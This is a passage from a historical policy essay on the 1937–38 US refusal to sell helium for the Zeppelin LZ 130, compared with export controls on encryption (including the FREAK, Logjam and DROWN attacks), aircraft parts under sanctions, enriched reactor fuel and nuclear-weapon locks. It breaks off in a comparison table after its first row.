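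There is a competing explanation for his timing. The fire had brought sympathy and attention, and Congress was already reconsidering the law. The catalogue record of the Senate Committee on Military Affairs' *Conservation of helium gas* (1937) dates the first hearing on the amending bill to 9 April, four weeks before the disaster. A request that had looked hopeless in 1934 may have looked promising by late May 1937. Both changes probably mattered, but the surviving evidence is not enough to say confidently how much each contributed.

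### Would free exports have put helium in the Hindenburg?

The answer depends on when exports became unrestricted. The best opportunity was just after R101 crashed, when the company was redesigning its next ship, Eckener was interested, and Britten was proposing to sell helium at cost. If Britten's bill had passed in 1931, the company might have built the Hindenburg with double cells, or at least kept that option open for longer.

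Supply would still have been a problem, since the first large American plant had made less helium per year in the 1920s than the Hindenburg needed for one filling. The US Navy was also about to add two large helium airships. Legal permission would have meant little without the extra production that Britten also wanted, and someone would have had to pay for it. Lack of money slowed work on the Hindenburg until the Nazi government began to fund it.

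By the end of 1934, permission alone would probably have come too late. The captains had seen the double cells and preferred hydrogen, which they could get without paying for imports or relying on Washington. They might still have used helium if it had been subsidised, or if they had been ordered to by the German government, which by then was paying for much of the ship. ZRS the Movie says the state-backed plans did not include the costly equipment for importing and handling helium. The page cites no document for this, but it fits the lack of any known application.

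Once the ship was flying, there were also physical obstacles to switching to helium. Dürr considered a source of ballast essential on a helium ship, and the Hindenburg had no equipment for recovering water from its engine exhaust. Simpler ways of taking on water had not worked well, because scooping it from the sea depended too much on the waves and drawing moisture from the air with silica gel required heavy equipment and a lot of power. Fitting the exhaust equipment required larger engine cars and propellers at the front instead of the back. Without it, the crew could still have flown on helium, but only by venting gas on every crossing or finding another way to keep the ship in balance.

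The claim that the embargo caused the Hindenburg's hydrogen fire is therefore too strong. The embargo may have contributed by making helium seem out of reach in the early 1930s, when the company was most open to using it, but that was years before the 1937 fire. Even if the Senate committee's bill had become law on the day of its first hearing, the company would have had only four weeks to buy the helium, ship it to Germany and convert an airship that was about to begin its season.

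## The helium sale that was agreed in 1937 and refused in 1938

New American legislation came too late for the Hindenburg but in time for its unfinished sister ship, LZ 130. Within a year of the fire, the American government agreed to sell helium for LZ 130, licensed a first shipment and then refused to deliver it. The documents on this dispute are much fuller than those on the Hindenburg, and they cover both the attempt to supply helium under conditions and the refusal that followed.

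### The cabinet's plan of May 1937

Harold Ickes (Interior), Cordell Hull (State), Harry Woodring (War), Claude Swanson (Navy) and Daniel Roper (Commerce) signed the letter that Roosevelt forwarded to Congress on 25 May 1937. They wrote that the United States, as a good neighbour, had a duty to share its surplus helium, partly to protect airship passengers. They also wanted to lower the cost of the gas, and they believed that competition from Walter Girdler's company kept the government plant's output low and its costs high. They proposed buying the company out, although they considered its asking price of about $600,000 exorbitant.

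A government monopoly would also have made export conditions easier to enforce, because a foreign airline would have had no other seller to turn to. If Girdler stayed in business, the secretaries wanted its exports to be subject to the same conditions as the government's.

Under their plan, the United States would serve as a "filling station" and export only top-up gas. The letter does not explain how a German ship would get there for its first filling. LZ 130 was being built in southern Germany, so it would have had to cross the Atlantic once on hydrogen, presumably without passengers.

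The plan would have kept German stocks small. The company intended to make 18 round trips in 1938. If LZ 130 topped up at both ends and lost as much gas on each crossing as Time expected, those trips would have required 18 × 300,000 cubic feet, or 5.4 million, in Germany over the whole season, which is less than one filling. Germany could still have seized the ship with about 7 million cubic feet inside it, but would then have had little helium to replace what the ship lost.

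### Why a leaking gas gave the supplier a hold

LZ 130 was expected to lose 9 tonnes of lift on a crossing, almost as much as its planned payload of roughly 10 tonnes. Unless it could replenish the helium, the company would have had to cancel bookings after a single crossing.

Carrying out the threat to stop selling would also have cost the United States little, which made the threat more believable. By Time's estimates, the US selling price was about a quarter of a cent per cubic foot above the cost of production. The full German order for 1938 would have brought in about $224,000, only some $45,000 more than the gas cost to make.

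The buyer's obvious defence was to stockpile helium. American authorities doubted that Germany could do this, to judge by the headline of Science News' *Germany Could Not Store Helium, Authorities Hold* (1938). The steel cylinders that the Germans sent to Texas each held 5,600 cubic feet under high pressure, so storing enough to fill LZ 130 once would have taken about 1,270 of them. But a determined government could have bought the cylinders, which is why the cabinet's plan limited how much gas left the country.

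Control of the helium supply gave the United States less leverage over a military airship than over a passenger liner. A military ship didn't have to earn fares and could leave behind much of its fuel on a short patrol, so it could keep flying after losing several flights' worth of helium. It could also refill with hydrogen. The secretaries' claim that a cutoff would ground every ship assumed that nobody would go back to hydrogen. That was a fair assumption about Eckener's passenger service after the fire, but not about the German air force.

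### The Helium Act of 1937 and the German order

The U.S. Congress amended the Helium Act on 1 September 1937. According to the Otago Daily Times, the new version let foreign buyers have helium for any purpose except a military one. Six cabinet members now had to agree to a sale. Papers Past's *Helium Supplies* reports that all six, including Interior Secretary Ickes, made up the National Munitions Control Board, whereas Time describes the Board's approval and the Interior Department's as separate steps. Either way, one refusal was enough to stop a sale. Three secretaries had held that power under the 1925 Act, so the amendment doubled the number of cabinet members who could block exports, even though it was intended to open them up.

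Germany was the only country to apply, and the Board approved its request in November 1937. Published figures for the quantity range from 17,900 to 18 million cubic feet, but most of them describe the same order. Time's account shows how the company arrived at it:

- First filling of LZ 130: about 7.1 million cubic feet
- Losses on 36 crossings, at 300,000 each: 10.8 million cubic feet
- Total for 1938: 17.9 million cubic feet

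Papers Past's *Supply of Helium* and the New Zealand Herald's *German Zeppelin* (1938) rounded this to 18 million. Popular Science, quoted in ZRS the Movie, gave 17 million for the same two uses. The Otago Daily Times' figure of 17,900 must be missing three zeros, because that much gas would have filled about one four-hundredth of the ship. The 2 million cubic feet in Time's *Quid Pro Quo* is the amount on the first export licence, which covered only part of the year's quota.

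The order equalled three-quarters of the main government plant's annual capacity and more than three times its actual output, so it would have helped with the high costs that the cabinet members had complained about.

The sale also departed from the cabinet's plan, which was to fill the ship in America. Instead, the Zeppelin company sent a freighter, the Dessau, to Houston with 486 empty cylinders, enough for about 2.7 million cubic feet. If LZ 130 had taken its first filling in Germany and then topped up at both ends of its route, about 12.5 million cubic feet would have gone to Germany during the season, compared with 5.4 million under the cabinet's plan. Shipping the gas in instalments still left the United States some control, since the first licence covered less than a third of one filling.

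### From licence to refusal

The Dominion's *Export of Helium* (1938) dates the licence to 8 February 1938. Joseph Green, the Board's executive secretary, signed it. The Germans wanted the helium for an airship, but to forestall criticism the Board explained that the United States had enough for several hundred years and could not morally withhold a gas with important medical uses. Hospitals used helium to treat asthma and croup.

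A licence allowed the export but did not settle the terms. On 12 March, Germany annexed Austria. Ten days later, the Dominion's correspondent in Washington reported that officials had been unable to write a contract that definitely ruled out military use, and that the two sides had not agreed on a price. No gas had left Texas. By 29 March, the London Times was reporting that Ickes had forbidden the export because he was not persuaded that Germany would keep the gas out of military hands.

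Time magazine attributed the change to Germany's annexation of Austria and the triumphant German speeches that followed. The timing is probably right, though the trouble over the contract may have begun earlier. A promise of peaceful use is hard to enforce by contract with any foreign government, and officials had issued the licence before solving that problem.

The German government formally asked in April what the United States meant to do. The Office of the Historian's *Refusal of the United States to sell helium to the German Government* lists six telegrams between the State Department and its ambassador in Berlin, from 13 April to 14 May. The department answered the first on 20 April, a week after it was sent. The next day, Ickes announced that the United States would not permit the shipment. According to Papers Past's *Gas for Airships*, his reason was that experts from the State Department,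 the Army and the Navy had established that the quantity was of military importance.

Eckener arrived in New York in early May to argue for the sale. He hoped to cross the Atlantic in the new ship on 10 August, his seventieth birthday. Roosevelt met Ickes and Solicitor General Robert Jackson at the White House, along with General Malin Craig, the Army's chief of staff, and Admiral William Leahy, the Navy's senior officer. According to the fullest press account, preserved in Papers Past, both officers told the President that the helium would not give Germany a weapon of any military importance. Within half an hour, the White House announced that Roosevelt had no legal power to override Ickes. The other five members had favoured the sale.

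The news reached the press on 11 May. Roosevelt's press secretary, Stephen Early, said the ban would last until every member agreed that the sale had no military importance. Eckener and the German ambassador met Roosevelt ten days later, and Eckener told reporters before sailing home that he was still hopeful (*Helium for Germany*, New Zealand Herald, 1938), but he never got the helium.

Roosevelt's claim that he was powerless was correct under the voting rule. The blog history *1938 Helium Controversy* (2018) says that the Solicitor General sided with Ickes, though it confusingly names the Secretary of State as the official with the final power. But Roosevelt could have pressed Ickes to change his vote, replaced him or asked Congress for a different rule. He evidently did not think helium for a German airship was worth a public fight with a cabinet member.

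### Ickes's case and Eckener's

There is a good argument that Ickes's refusal was consistent with the 1937 plan he had signed. The plan relied on filling ships in America and exporting little, but the 1938 sale would have sent an entire first filling to Germany. The plan's other safeguard was the threat of a cutoff, which would have had little effect on a government that was already preparing for war and could make hydrogen. That left only a promise, and officials could not draft a contract that secured it.

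Eckener's sincerity could not solve this problem, because he did not control what the German state did with his ships. Thomas Slate, the inventor of an all-metal airship, warned a Senate subcommittee in May 1937 that Germany wanted helium for military use and that Eckener was the "unwilling tool" of German militarists, according to the Press' *Export of Helium Gas* (1937). Slate worked on a competing design, which may have influenced his testimony. But the German government had paid for much of the Hindenburg, and Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, had publicly backed the completion of LZ 130. After Germany annexed Austria, it was reasonable to doubt that its government would respect a clause in a helium contract.

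Ickes had a weaker case about the military value of the gas. He cited experts from the State, War and Navy departments, but the heads of all three departments voted for the sale, and the two most senior officers in the armed forces contradicted him in front of the President. Junior experts may have disagreed with their superiors, or they may have answered a narrower question, such as whether 18 million cubic feet was a large amount by military standards. It was a large amount for a plant that made only 5 million a year, but that doesn't mean Germany could have done much with it.

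Eckener had the stronger argument. He had told senators in 1937 that fighter planes could easily shoot down a Zeppelin, and the American chiefs evidently agreed that helium airships were no great threat. Without helium, Germany could still fly military airships on hydrogen, as it had in the First World War. Passengers had the most to lose from a refusal, because Eckener now considered hydrogen unacceptable for passenger flights.

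He could also complain of unfair treatment. Congress had changed the law with German airships in mind, the Board had approved the order and Green had signed a licence. The Zeppelin company had redesigned LZ 130 for helium and given up nearly half the berths. The Spectator's *For Military Purposes* (1938) also found the American position inconsistent, since the United States freely exported a dozen other commodities that foreign armed forces used extensively. That objection is fair but limited, because Germany could buy most goods elsewhere, while the United States had almost all the helium and could therefore refuse it effectively.

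According to the press account of the White House meeting, informed observers in Washington had no doubt that domestic politics played the major role, because Ickes had ambitions and refusing the sale would please voters hostile to Germany. These observers are anonymous, and Ickes could have believed in the decision even if it also helped him politically. He was certainly proud of it, and wrote in a later letter to Time (*March of Ickes*) that he enjoyed the magazine's admission that he had been right almost as much as hearing that Hitler hated him for it.

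Ickes did not object to all exports. After the refusal, Time reported that Hull had released 220,000 cubic feet of helium to Poland for a balloon flight into the stratosphere. The 1937 plan had allowed small scientific orders, and this one was about one-eightieth the size of Germany's. If the same voting rule applied, Ickes must have agreed to the release.

### LZ 130 on hydrogen

The company began filling LZ 130 with hydrogen on 15 August 1938, three months after the announcement in Washington, and the ship first flew on 14 September. Some of the safety work done for helium was still useful with hydrogen. On one flight of nearly 26 hours, the exhaust equipment recovered about nine tons of water, which reduced the need to release hydrogen. The builders had also treated the cords joining the cover's panels with graphite to make them more conductive, as a precaution against the kind of spark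 the German inquiry had suspected.

The German Air Ministry allowed the ship to fly until 1 September 1939, but only without passengers and outside the tropics. It made 30 flights, spent 409 hours in the air and covered 36,550 kilometres. Some of the flights were for propaganda. In December 1938 it flew over the Sudetenland, which Germany had just taken from Czechoslovakia, and dropped leaflets urging people to vote for Hitler.

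Other flights were military. Ernst Breuning, who ran radio development for the Air Ministry, arranged with the company to use the ship as a flying laboratory for radio surveillance. The passenger cabins held receivers and measuring instruments, and his engineers came aboard posing as civilian passengers. In July 1939 the ship spent 45 hours over the North Sea. From 2 to 4 August it flew up the east coast of Britain as far as the Shetland Isles, looking for evidence that the tall masts on the coast belonged to a radar system.

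The masts did belong to a radar system, which detected the airship, but the Germans failed to identify the system. Breuning later blamed General Wolfgang Martini, the air force's head of signals, whose own radio transmissions had drowned out the frequencies the British were using. Martini said after the war that the scientists aboard had picked up signals but concluded that these had nothing to do with detecting aircraft.

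The last flight was on 20 August 1939, less than two weeks before Germany invaded Poland. In February 1940, Göring ordered the ship destroyed, along with the old Graf Zeppelin and the unfinished frame of the next ship, because the air force wanted the metal for aeroplanes. Workers finished taking the ships apart in April.

### What the refusal achieved

The refusal ended passenger service, because neither Eckener nor the Air Ministry would now accept hydrogen for paying travellers. The common account of the Hindenburg would suggest instead that passengers went back to flying with hydrogen. No passengers flew on LZ 130, so the refusal made them safer only by ending a service that helium could have made much safer. The planned season would have offered 1,440 places, at 40 berths a crossing.

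The refusal did not protect the people who still flew under some 200,000 cubic metres of hydrogen. The first flight carried 74 people and the second 85, including crew, company officials and technicians. The gas harmed none of them, but 30 flights are far too few to show that the risk was small.

The refusal did very little to keep Germany from using the airship for military purposes. Ickes was right to expect such use, as the flights along the British coast showed. But those flights used hydrogen, so withholding helium did not prevent them. It may even have made them easier to arrange, since a ship making 18 round trips to America each year would have had much less time for flights over the North Sea. On the other hand, a helium liner could have carried hidden receivers on its regular route, and an American inspector at Lakehurst might not have found them.

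Later events supported Craig and Leahy's judgement more than that of the experts Ickes cited. The German air force had two large airships at the outbreak of war and chose to scrap both. Helium would have removed the danger of burning gas, but the ships would still have been large and slow. The best evidence for the experts' view is the US Navy's wartime use of helium blimps, but Germany had no comparable blimp fleet and wanted the gas for a passenger Zeppelin.

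The refusal also ended the leverage that the 1937 plan had tried to create, because American officials had nothing left to withhold and no influence over how the Germans used the ship. While the company was waiting for gas, they could have insisted on filling the ship at Lakehurst, delivering the helium in smaller instalments or placing inspectors aboard. Conditional supply might have failed too, since Germany could have taken the first filling and broken its word. But it would have put an American inspector close to the ship, and if Germany had diverted the first 2 million cubic feet, the United States would have learned of its bad faith at a fairly small loss.

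The refusal nearly ended the airship industry. Eckener said he did not see how Zeppelin operations could continue, and in August 1939 Science News (1939) carried the headline "Germany Abandons Airships Because They Lack Helium". The refusal also disappointed American enthusiasts, who had counted on a successful LZ 130 to revive interest in building airships in the United States. Even with helium, the industry might not have lasted much longer. The company had hoped to start its Atlantic service in June 1938, so if the gas had arrived on time, LZ 130 would have carried passengers for about fifteen months before the war.

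## Other controlled inputs: encryption, aircraft parts, reactor fuel and nuclear safety devices

The helium dispute involved one buyer and, in the end, one airship, so it cannot show what usually happens when a government controls a safer input. Four later cases allow some comparison. In the 1990s the United States let companies export encryption freely only if it was weak. American and European sanctions have cut Iranian and Russian airlines off from aircraft parts. American law restricts exports of reactor fuel that would also work in a bomb. The United States has also had to decide whether to share the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon.

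Governments withheld the safer version of encryption and aircraft parts, as the United States did with helium. The United States instead withheld the more dangerous version of reactor fuel and helped buyers switch to the safer one.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits (zeros and ones). An eavesdropper can try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number to try. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. Compared with a 40-bit key, a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values, and a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^26 times as many.

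Until the 1990s American law treated nearly all encryption as a munition, so an exporter needed a separate licence for each customer. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) describes a 1992 compromise in which the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, agreed with the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security on faster approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. Diffie and Landau estimate that an ordinary personal computer could then break one message in about a month. Both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company that stood to gain from looser rules, but that does not affect the arithmetic behind their estimate.

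Even allowing this weak encryption was a real concession by the NSA. Interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record, and it cannot do that well without reading them. If a few per cent of the world's traffic had used 40-bit keys, the agency would have had serious trouble sorting it.

The encryption policy was stranger than the helium embargo because the United States withheld the safer product and approved a deliberately weakened one for export. The weakness that made this product acceptable for export also exposed its users to criminals. In the earlier case, the United States refused to sell Germany helium but didn't sell Germany hydrogen instead.

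The government later tried conditional supply. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes a policy announced in 1996 that let companies export encryption with keys of any length if it had a "key recovery" feature, which allowed someone other than the user to obtain the key so that investigators could read the messages. Companies could also export 56-bit products without the feature if they promised to develop it within two years. These were conditions on design, but they made the product less secure for its user, because the spare key could be stolen. Business, consumer and privacy groups objected to the role the policy gave the government.

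In 1998 the government dropped the promise it had required for 56-bit exports. By January 2000 companies could export encryption of any strength, after a technical review, to private users everywhere except in seven countries that the United States listed as supporters of terrorism.

Buyers had several substitutes in the meantime. European and Asian companies sold strong encryption to customers whom American firms could not supply. Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote a free email program called Pretty Good Privacy with keys far longer than the rules allowed. A grand jury investigated him for more than a year and then dropped the case. MIT Press printed the program's code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government did not try to stop it.

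Most people, though, used whatever security came with their software, and much of that software was American. The rules therefore weakened encryption inside the United States as well, although no law restricted its use there. Diffie and Landau give three reasons:

- A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, so it needed products it could export.
- Designers have to build security into a system from the start, and adding it to a finished product works badly.
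- Making two versions was expensive, and a stronger domestic version would have told foreign customers that they were getting something worse.

The helium embargo had no such effect in the United States, where the Navy kept all the helium it wanted. Encryption export rules were only part of the reason for poor security, though. Encryption requires a large upfront investment and brings little benefit until nearly everyone uses it. According to Diffie and Landau, it still protected only a tiny share of the world's communications when the rules were relaxed.

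### How the weakened ciphers came back

A browser and a website begin a secure connection by agreeing on a cipher, or method of encryption, that both support. In 2015 and 2016 researchers published three attacks that exploited the export ciphers, which many servers had continued to support long after 2000. Keeping them had seemed harmless because two modern machines would choose a stronger cipher.

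In the FREAK attack, an attacker between browser and server alters the opening messages to request a weak, export-grade key. The server sends one, a faulty browser accepts it, and the attacker breaks the key and reads the traffic. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet and found that more than a third of servers with browser-trusted certificates would supply such a key.

Logjam, made public in May 2015, did the same to Diffie-Hellman, a different method of agreeing on keys. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) traced it to a flaw in the protocol itself, so it affected every modern browser. The attack took little computing per connection because the hardest part of the calculation depends only on a large number that many servers share. After a week of computing for one such number, the researchers could break individual connections in about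 a minute. Because 82 per cent of the vulnerable servers used the same number, the researchers could compromise connections to 7 per cent of the million most popular sites.

The third attack, DROWN, worked even if the browser refused weak encryption, as long as the server still supported SSLv2, an obsolete 1990s protocol, and used the same private key for old and new connections. The attacker recorded modern connections, then sent the server about 40,000 probes in the old protocol and used its replies to work out a session key. The general form of the attack depended on 40-bit export ciphers. According to *DROWN*, the paper that introduced the attack, decrypting a connection took less than eight hours and $440 of rented computing.

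| Attack and date | Servers with trusted certificates | Top million websites | All servers offering secure web connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK, March 2015 | 36.7% | 9.6% | 26.3% |
| Logjam, May 2015 | 3.4% | 8.4% | No figure |
| DROWN, March 2016 | 22% | 25% | 33% |

Many servers probably appear in more than one row, so the percentages cannot be added together. They include all servers that were vulnerable to attack, whether or not anyone attacked them. The DROWN researchers had no reason to think anyone had used their method before they published it.

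A few companies accounted for much of the large FREAK figure. The cryptographer Matthew Green's *Attack of the week* (Cryptography Engineering, 2015) reports that the great majority of the exposed sites seemed to belong to content delivery networks such as Akamai, which serve web pages for other organisations. When those companies changed their settings, the share of trusted servers at risk dropped to 6.5 per cent in about a week. Among the top million sites, which had more separate owners, the share fell only from 9.6 to 8.5 per cent. The sites still exposed on 10 March 2015 included those of the US Senate, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the University of Michigan.

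Developers put deliberately weak ciphers into these protocols only because of the export rules, but other failures contributed to the vulnerabilities. Server operators had fifteen years to turn the old ciphers off, programmers had introduced the browser faults behind FREAK, and SSLv2 had other serious weaknesses. Software is a durable input, and the unsafe version outlasted the policy. Operators eventually fixed most of the problem, though about 1.2 per cent of secure web servers were still vulnerable to DROWN in 2019.

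### Aircraft parts

An airliner needs a steady supply of approved replacement parts, along with manuals, software updates and advice from its manufacturer. The approved part is the safer input here. An airline that cannot buy one may take a part from a grounded aircraft, use a smuggled or copied part, or leave the old part in service for longer. It can also switch to aircraft from a country that will still sell to it.

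The United States has restricted sales of aircraft and parts to Iran for most of the time since the 1979 revolution. The ban is not quite complete, because officials can license parts case by case for the safety of civil aviation. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States and the European Union cut off supplies of aircraft and parts to Russian airlines, which carried most of their passengers on Airbus and Boeing aircraft.

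Sanctions could either raise or lower the risk of accidents. *Do sanctions spell disaster?*, a study of technological accidents across countries, compares sanctions to a recession. Companies under sanctions use their equipment less, which reduces the risk of an accident, but they also earn less and cut spending on safety, which increases the risk. The study argues that governments can make companies maintain their standards, and that democratic governments have more reason to do so because voters can remove them. It finds that sanctions increase accident damage only in countries that are not democracies.

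Iran and Russia belong to the group for which the study would predict harm. But the study covers technology in general, and its explanation depends on lost income, not missing parts. An Iranian airline that sanctions had made poorer might cut its maintenance even if it could buy any part it wanted. An increase in crashes under sanctions would therefore not be enough to show that withholding parts caused them.

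Iran's worst airline crashes illustrate the difficulty. In 2009 a Russian-built Tupolev belonging to Caspian Airlines crashed after an engine failure, killing 168 people. In 2011 an old Iran Air Boeing 727 crashed in snow, killing more than 70. In 2014 an IrAn-140, a Ukrainian design assembled in Iran, crashed, killing about 40. In 2018 an ATR 72 turboprop hit a mountain in bad weather with 66 people aboard.

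The Tupolev did not depend on American parts, so a shortage of them cannot explain its engine failure. Sanctions may still have contributed to that crash and the IrAn-140's, because they are one reason Iranian airlines were flying those aircraft. Sanctions also help explain why Iran Air was still using the 727, which Boeing had stopped making in 1984. In the ATR crash, the weather and the crew's decisions matter at least as much as the condition of the aircraft. A fair test would compare Iranian airlines' accidents per flight with those of airlines of similar wealth, using similar aircraft over similar terrain, but Iran has too few crashes for a precise answer.

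Iran's experience also shows why buyers are wary of a supplier's promise. After the nuclear agreement of 2015, Iran Air ordered about 200 new Airbus, Boeing and ATR aircraft. It had received 11 when the United States left the agreement in May 2018, and only five more arrived before American sanctions returned that August.

Russia started from a stronger position, with a large modern fleet already in the country. It kept hundreds of aircraft that foreign companies had leased to its airlines, let the airlines strip some for parts, and brought in other parts through third countries. In 2022 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body for air travel, issued a formal warning about Russia's safety oversight. The warning is evidence of a weaker system for checking aircraft, but it does not measure how many aircraft were unsafe.

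The accidents since then are as hard to interpret as Iran's. In September 2023 a Ural Airlines Airbus with a hydraulic fault ran short of fuel and landed in a field, and everyone survived. In July 2025 all 48 people aboard an Antonov An-24 died when it crashed in the Russian Far East. The plane was Soviet-built, nearly 50 years old, and needed no Western parts. Sanctions may have made such aircraft harder to replace, but small Russian airlines were flying them long before 2022. The war has also closed airspace, disrupted satellite navigation and changed which routes Russian airlines fly, so a simple comparison of accidents before and after 2022 can't separate the effect of sanctions from the effects of these other changes.

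Aircraft parts are the closest match to the popular helium story, because refusing to export them leaves passengers flying with worse equipment. However, the evidence on safety is weakest in this case. Maintenance probably suffers when an airline loses its manufacturer's support, but the number of accidents this has caused is unknown.

### Reactor fuel

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that most easily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share. Low-enriched uranium contains less than 20 per cent, and highly enriched uranium contains 20 per cent or more. Uranium enriched above about 90 per cent is suitable for nuclear weapons.

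Research reactors produce neutrons for experiments, medicine and treating silicon used in electronics. They are much smaller than power stations but need more highly enriched fuel. World Nuclear News' *Fuel plates milestone for FRM-II conversion* (2026) says that most research reactors built up to the late 1970s used highly enriched uranium, in some cases enriched to 93 per cent. The main worry is that a government or a thief could make a bomb from this fuel, rather than that it makes a reactor accident more likely. Low-enriched uranium is therefore the safer input, and international efforts to switch reactors to it began in the late 1970s.

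In 1992 Congress put pressure on reactor operators to switch. The Schumer Amendment, named after Charles Schumer, then a congressman from New York, allows the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to license an export of highly enriched uranium for a research reactor only if three things are true. The text in the U.S. Code's *42 USC 2160d* requires that:

1. No less enriched fuel exists that the reactor can use.
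2. The buyer has promised to switch when such a fuel becomes available.
3. The United States is actively developing one.

The third requirement is unusual because it binds the supplier. If the government stopped working on a safer fuel, it could no longer license the dangerous one. The helium laws did not commit the United States to helping a foreign airline fly safely. The amendment also gave reactor operators a reason to cooperate, because reactors use up their fuel and an operator who refused to switch could lose access to American uranium.

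A substitute fuel had to be denser in uranium, because a reactor core holds a fixed volume of fuel and needs a certain amount of uranium-235. Supplying that amount with uranium enriched to 20 per cent instead of 95 per cent takes about 4.75 times as much uranium (95 ÷ 20), and in practice somewhat more, because the additional uranium absorbs neutrons. Moderately denser fuel was enough for many reactors, which had room to spare, but not for the most powerful ones, which had small cores designed around highly enriched uranium.

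American engineers did much of the conversion work for foreign operators. *Operating Reactor on Lower Enriched Nuclear Fuel* (gHale, 2026) describes the conversion of BR2, a Belgian reactor that makes about a quarter of the world's molybdenum-99, which is used in medical scans. More than a dozen specialists from Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, have supported the project, which has taken ten years so far. BR2's operators rearrange its core between runs to suit different users, so the engineers had to show that the new fuel would be safe in many arrangements. The operators have sent their safety case to the regulator and hope for approval in 2027.

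The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department agency behind these conversions, counts a Japanese test reactor at Kyoto University as the 111th to stop using highly enriched uranium. But its total includes reactors "converted or verified as shut down", so some of the 111 never switched to the safer fuel. Their operators closed them instead, perhaps because of age or cost. Closing a reactor removes the danger of theft once the fuel has gone, but it also ends the research, so it is more like the end of Zeppelin passenger flights than a switch to helium.

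The 1992 law did not cause all the conversions either. The programme was more than ten years old by then, and operators received technical help as well as pressure. It is hard to say how many would have converted with only the help or only the pressure.

### Medical isotopes

Hospitals created a separate demand for highly enriched uranium. Molybdenum-99 decays into technetium-99m, which doctors use in more than 40,000 procedures a day in the United States, mostly to diagnose heart disease and cancer. Producers made molybdenum-99 by putting small uranium targets into a reactor, and many of these contained highly enriched uranium. A sudden export ban could have left patients without scans, and in 2005 Congress loosened the Schumer Amendment for isotope producers in several countries.

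The American Medical Isotopes Production Act of 2012 took a slower approach. It directed the Energy Department to help establish isotope production in the United States, which used nearly half the world's supply and made none. NNSA signed agreements with eight companies and paid national laboratories to help develop 14 technologies. It also helped foreign producers convert to low-enriched targets, and lists NTP Radioisotopes in South Africa, which converted in 2017, and Curium in the Netherlands, which converted in 2018. Australia's producer had always used low-enriched targets.

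The law delayed the export ban until there was enough of the safer product. In December 2021 the Secretaries of Energy and Health certified that producers could meet the needs of American patients without highly enriched uranium, which triggered the ban. By contrast, Ickes refused to export helium in 1938, when the only other lifting gas was hydrogen.

### Germany's FRM II

FRM II, a research reactor at the Technical University of Munich, began operating in 2005 on highly enriched uranium, long after most other countries had stopped designing reactors that used it. World Nuclear News gives the enrichment as over 95 per cent. The United States objected to the design, but Germany obtained uranium from Russia. Even withholding the riskier input fails if another supplier will sell it.

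The university had a serious technical argument. FRM II's very small core lets it produce an intense stream of neutrons from only 20 megawatts of heat, but no low-enriched fuel available when it was built was dense enough for that core. American critics replied that the designers could have chosen a larger core. The disagreement was therefore partly about whether to treat the design as fixed. The Hindenburg's extra cabins similarly made a later change to helium harder.

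The German operating licence originally required the reactor to switch to less enriched fuel by the end of 2010, but it was still using the old fuel in November 2026. The planned replacement is a solid alloy of uranium with 10 per cent molybdenum, which is much denser than the usual fuel of particles spread through aluminium. The French company Framatome has made the first two full-size plates to test the manufacturing method. They are made with depleted uranium, which contains very little uranium-235, and will never go into the reactor. Radiation tests of the real fuel should start in 2028.

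BR2, like FRM II, has not yet converted from highly enriched fuel. FRM II differs in that its designers chose this fuel when the risk was already well known and a programme to phase out the fuel had existed for decades.

### Nuclear safety devices

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon so that a thief or rogue officer cannot arm the weapon without the code. A PAL is added to a weapon rather than replacing a part, so it only loosely fits the definition of a safer input. But a government that has the device faces the same choice about whether to share it, and a weapon with a PAL does the same military job as one without.

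The United States began putting PALs on its weapons in Europe in the early 1960s. It had reason to want them on Soviet weapons too, since Americans would have been among the victims of an unauthorised Soviet launch. American officials therefore told the Soviet Union about the idea and discussed it publicly.

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studies when governments give this kind of help, comparing American dealings with the Soviet Union, post-Soviet Russia, China and Pakistan. He argues that a shared interest in preventing accidents was not enough to produce cooperation, and that much depended on how complicated the technology was. A government can explain the basic idea of a coded lock in a speech, but a modern system is difficult to copy from a description because engineers have to fit it to a particular warhead and much of what they know is not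 written down. Sharing that knowledge requires experts who already know and trust one another.

American and Russian weapons scientists developed such ties around the end of the Cold War, and in the 1990s the United States helped Russia protect its warheads and nuclear material. China asked for help with PALs in the same decade, but the United States refused. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States gave Pakistan equipment and training to guard its weapons but did not give it PALs. Pakistani officials also worried that American locks might contain a hidden means of disabling the weapons.

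There were reasonable arguments against sharing the locks. Engineers who explain how a lock fits into a warhead may reveal how their own warheads work, or help the other side improve its designs. American law and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also limit such help. And a government that trusts its locks might spread its weapons among more bases or keep them readier to fire, which could cancel some of the benefit. The argument for sharing is that without an American lock, a weapon may have a worse lock or none. This argument is stronger than the same one about Zeppelins, because refusing to make Soviet or Chinese weapons safer could not eliminate them.

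Ding's explanation fits his cases, but he has only a few, and all involve the same supplier. Trust between scientists is also hard to separate from relations between governments. American and Russian scientists could meet often in the 1990s because their governments allowed it, and the same goodwill between governments may have led to the sharing. No country has had an unauthorised nuclear explosion, with or without American locks, so the effect of sharing on safety is impossible to measure.

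RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies this history to AI. It suggests that the United States may again want to make a competitor safer to protect itself, and that contact between experts now may make cooperation possible later. It also warns that technical help could advance Chinese AI, so it considers it safer to start with procedures for managing risk and reporting incidents. Sharing procedures would avoid giving away capabilities, but it would provide much less than sharing a PAL, because procedures cannot physically prevent anyone from acting unsafely.

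### The cases compared

| Case | What the supplier withheld | Substitute | What buyers did | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helium, 1938 | The safer gas | Hydrogen | Flew LZ 130 on hydrogen without passengers | Passengers stopped flying; crews still faced the fire risk |
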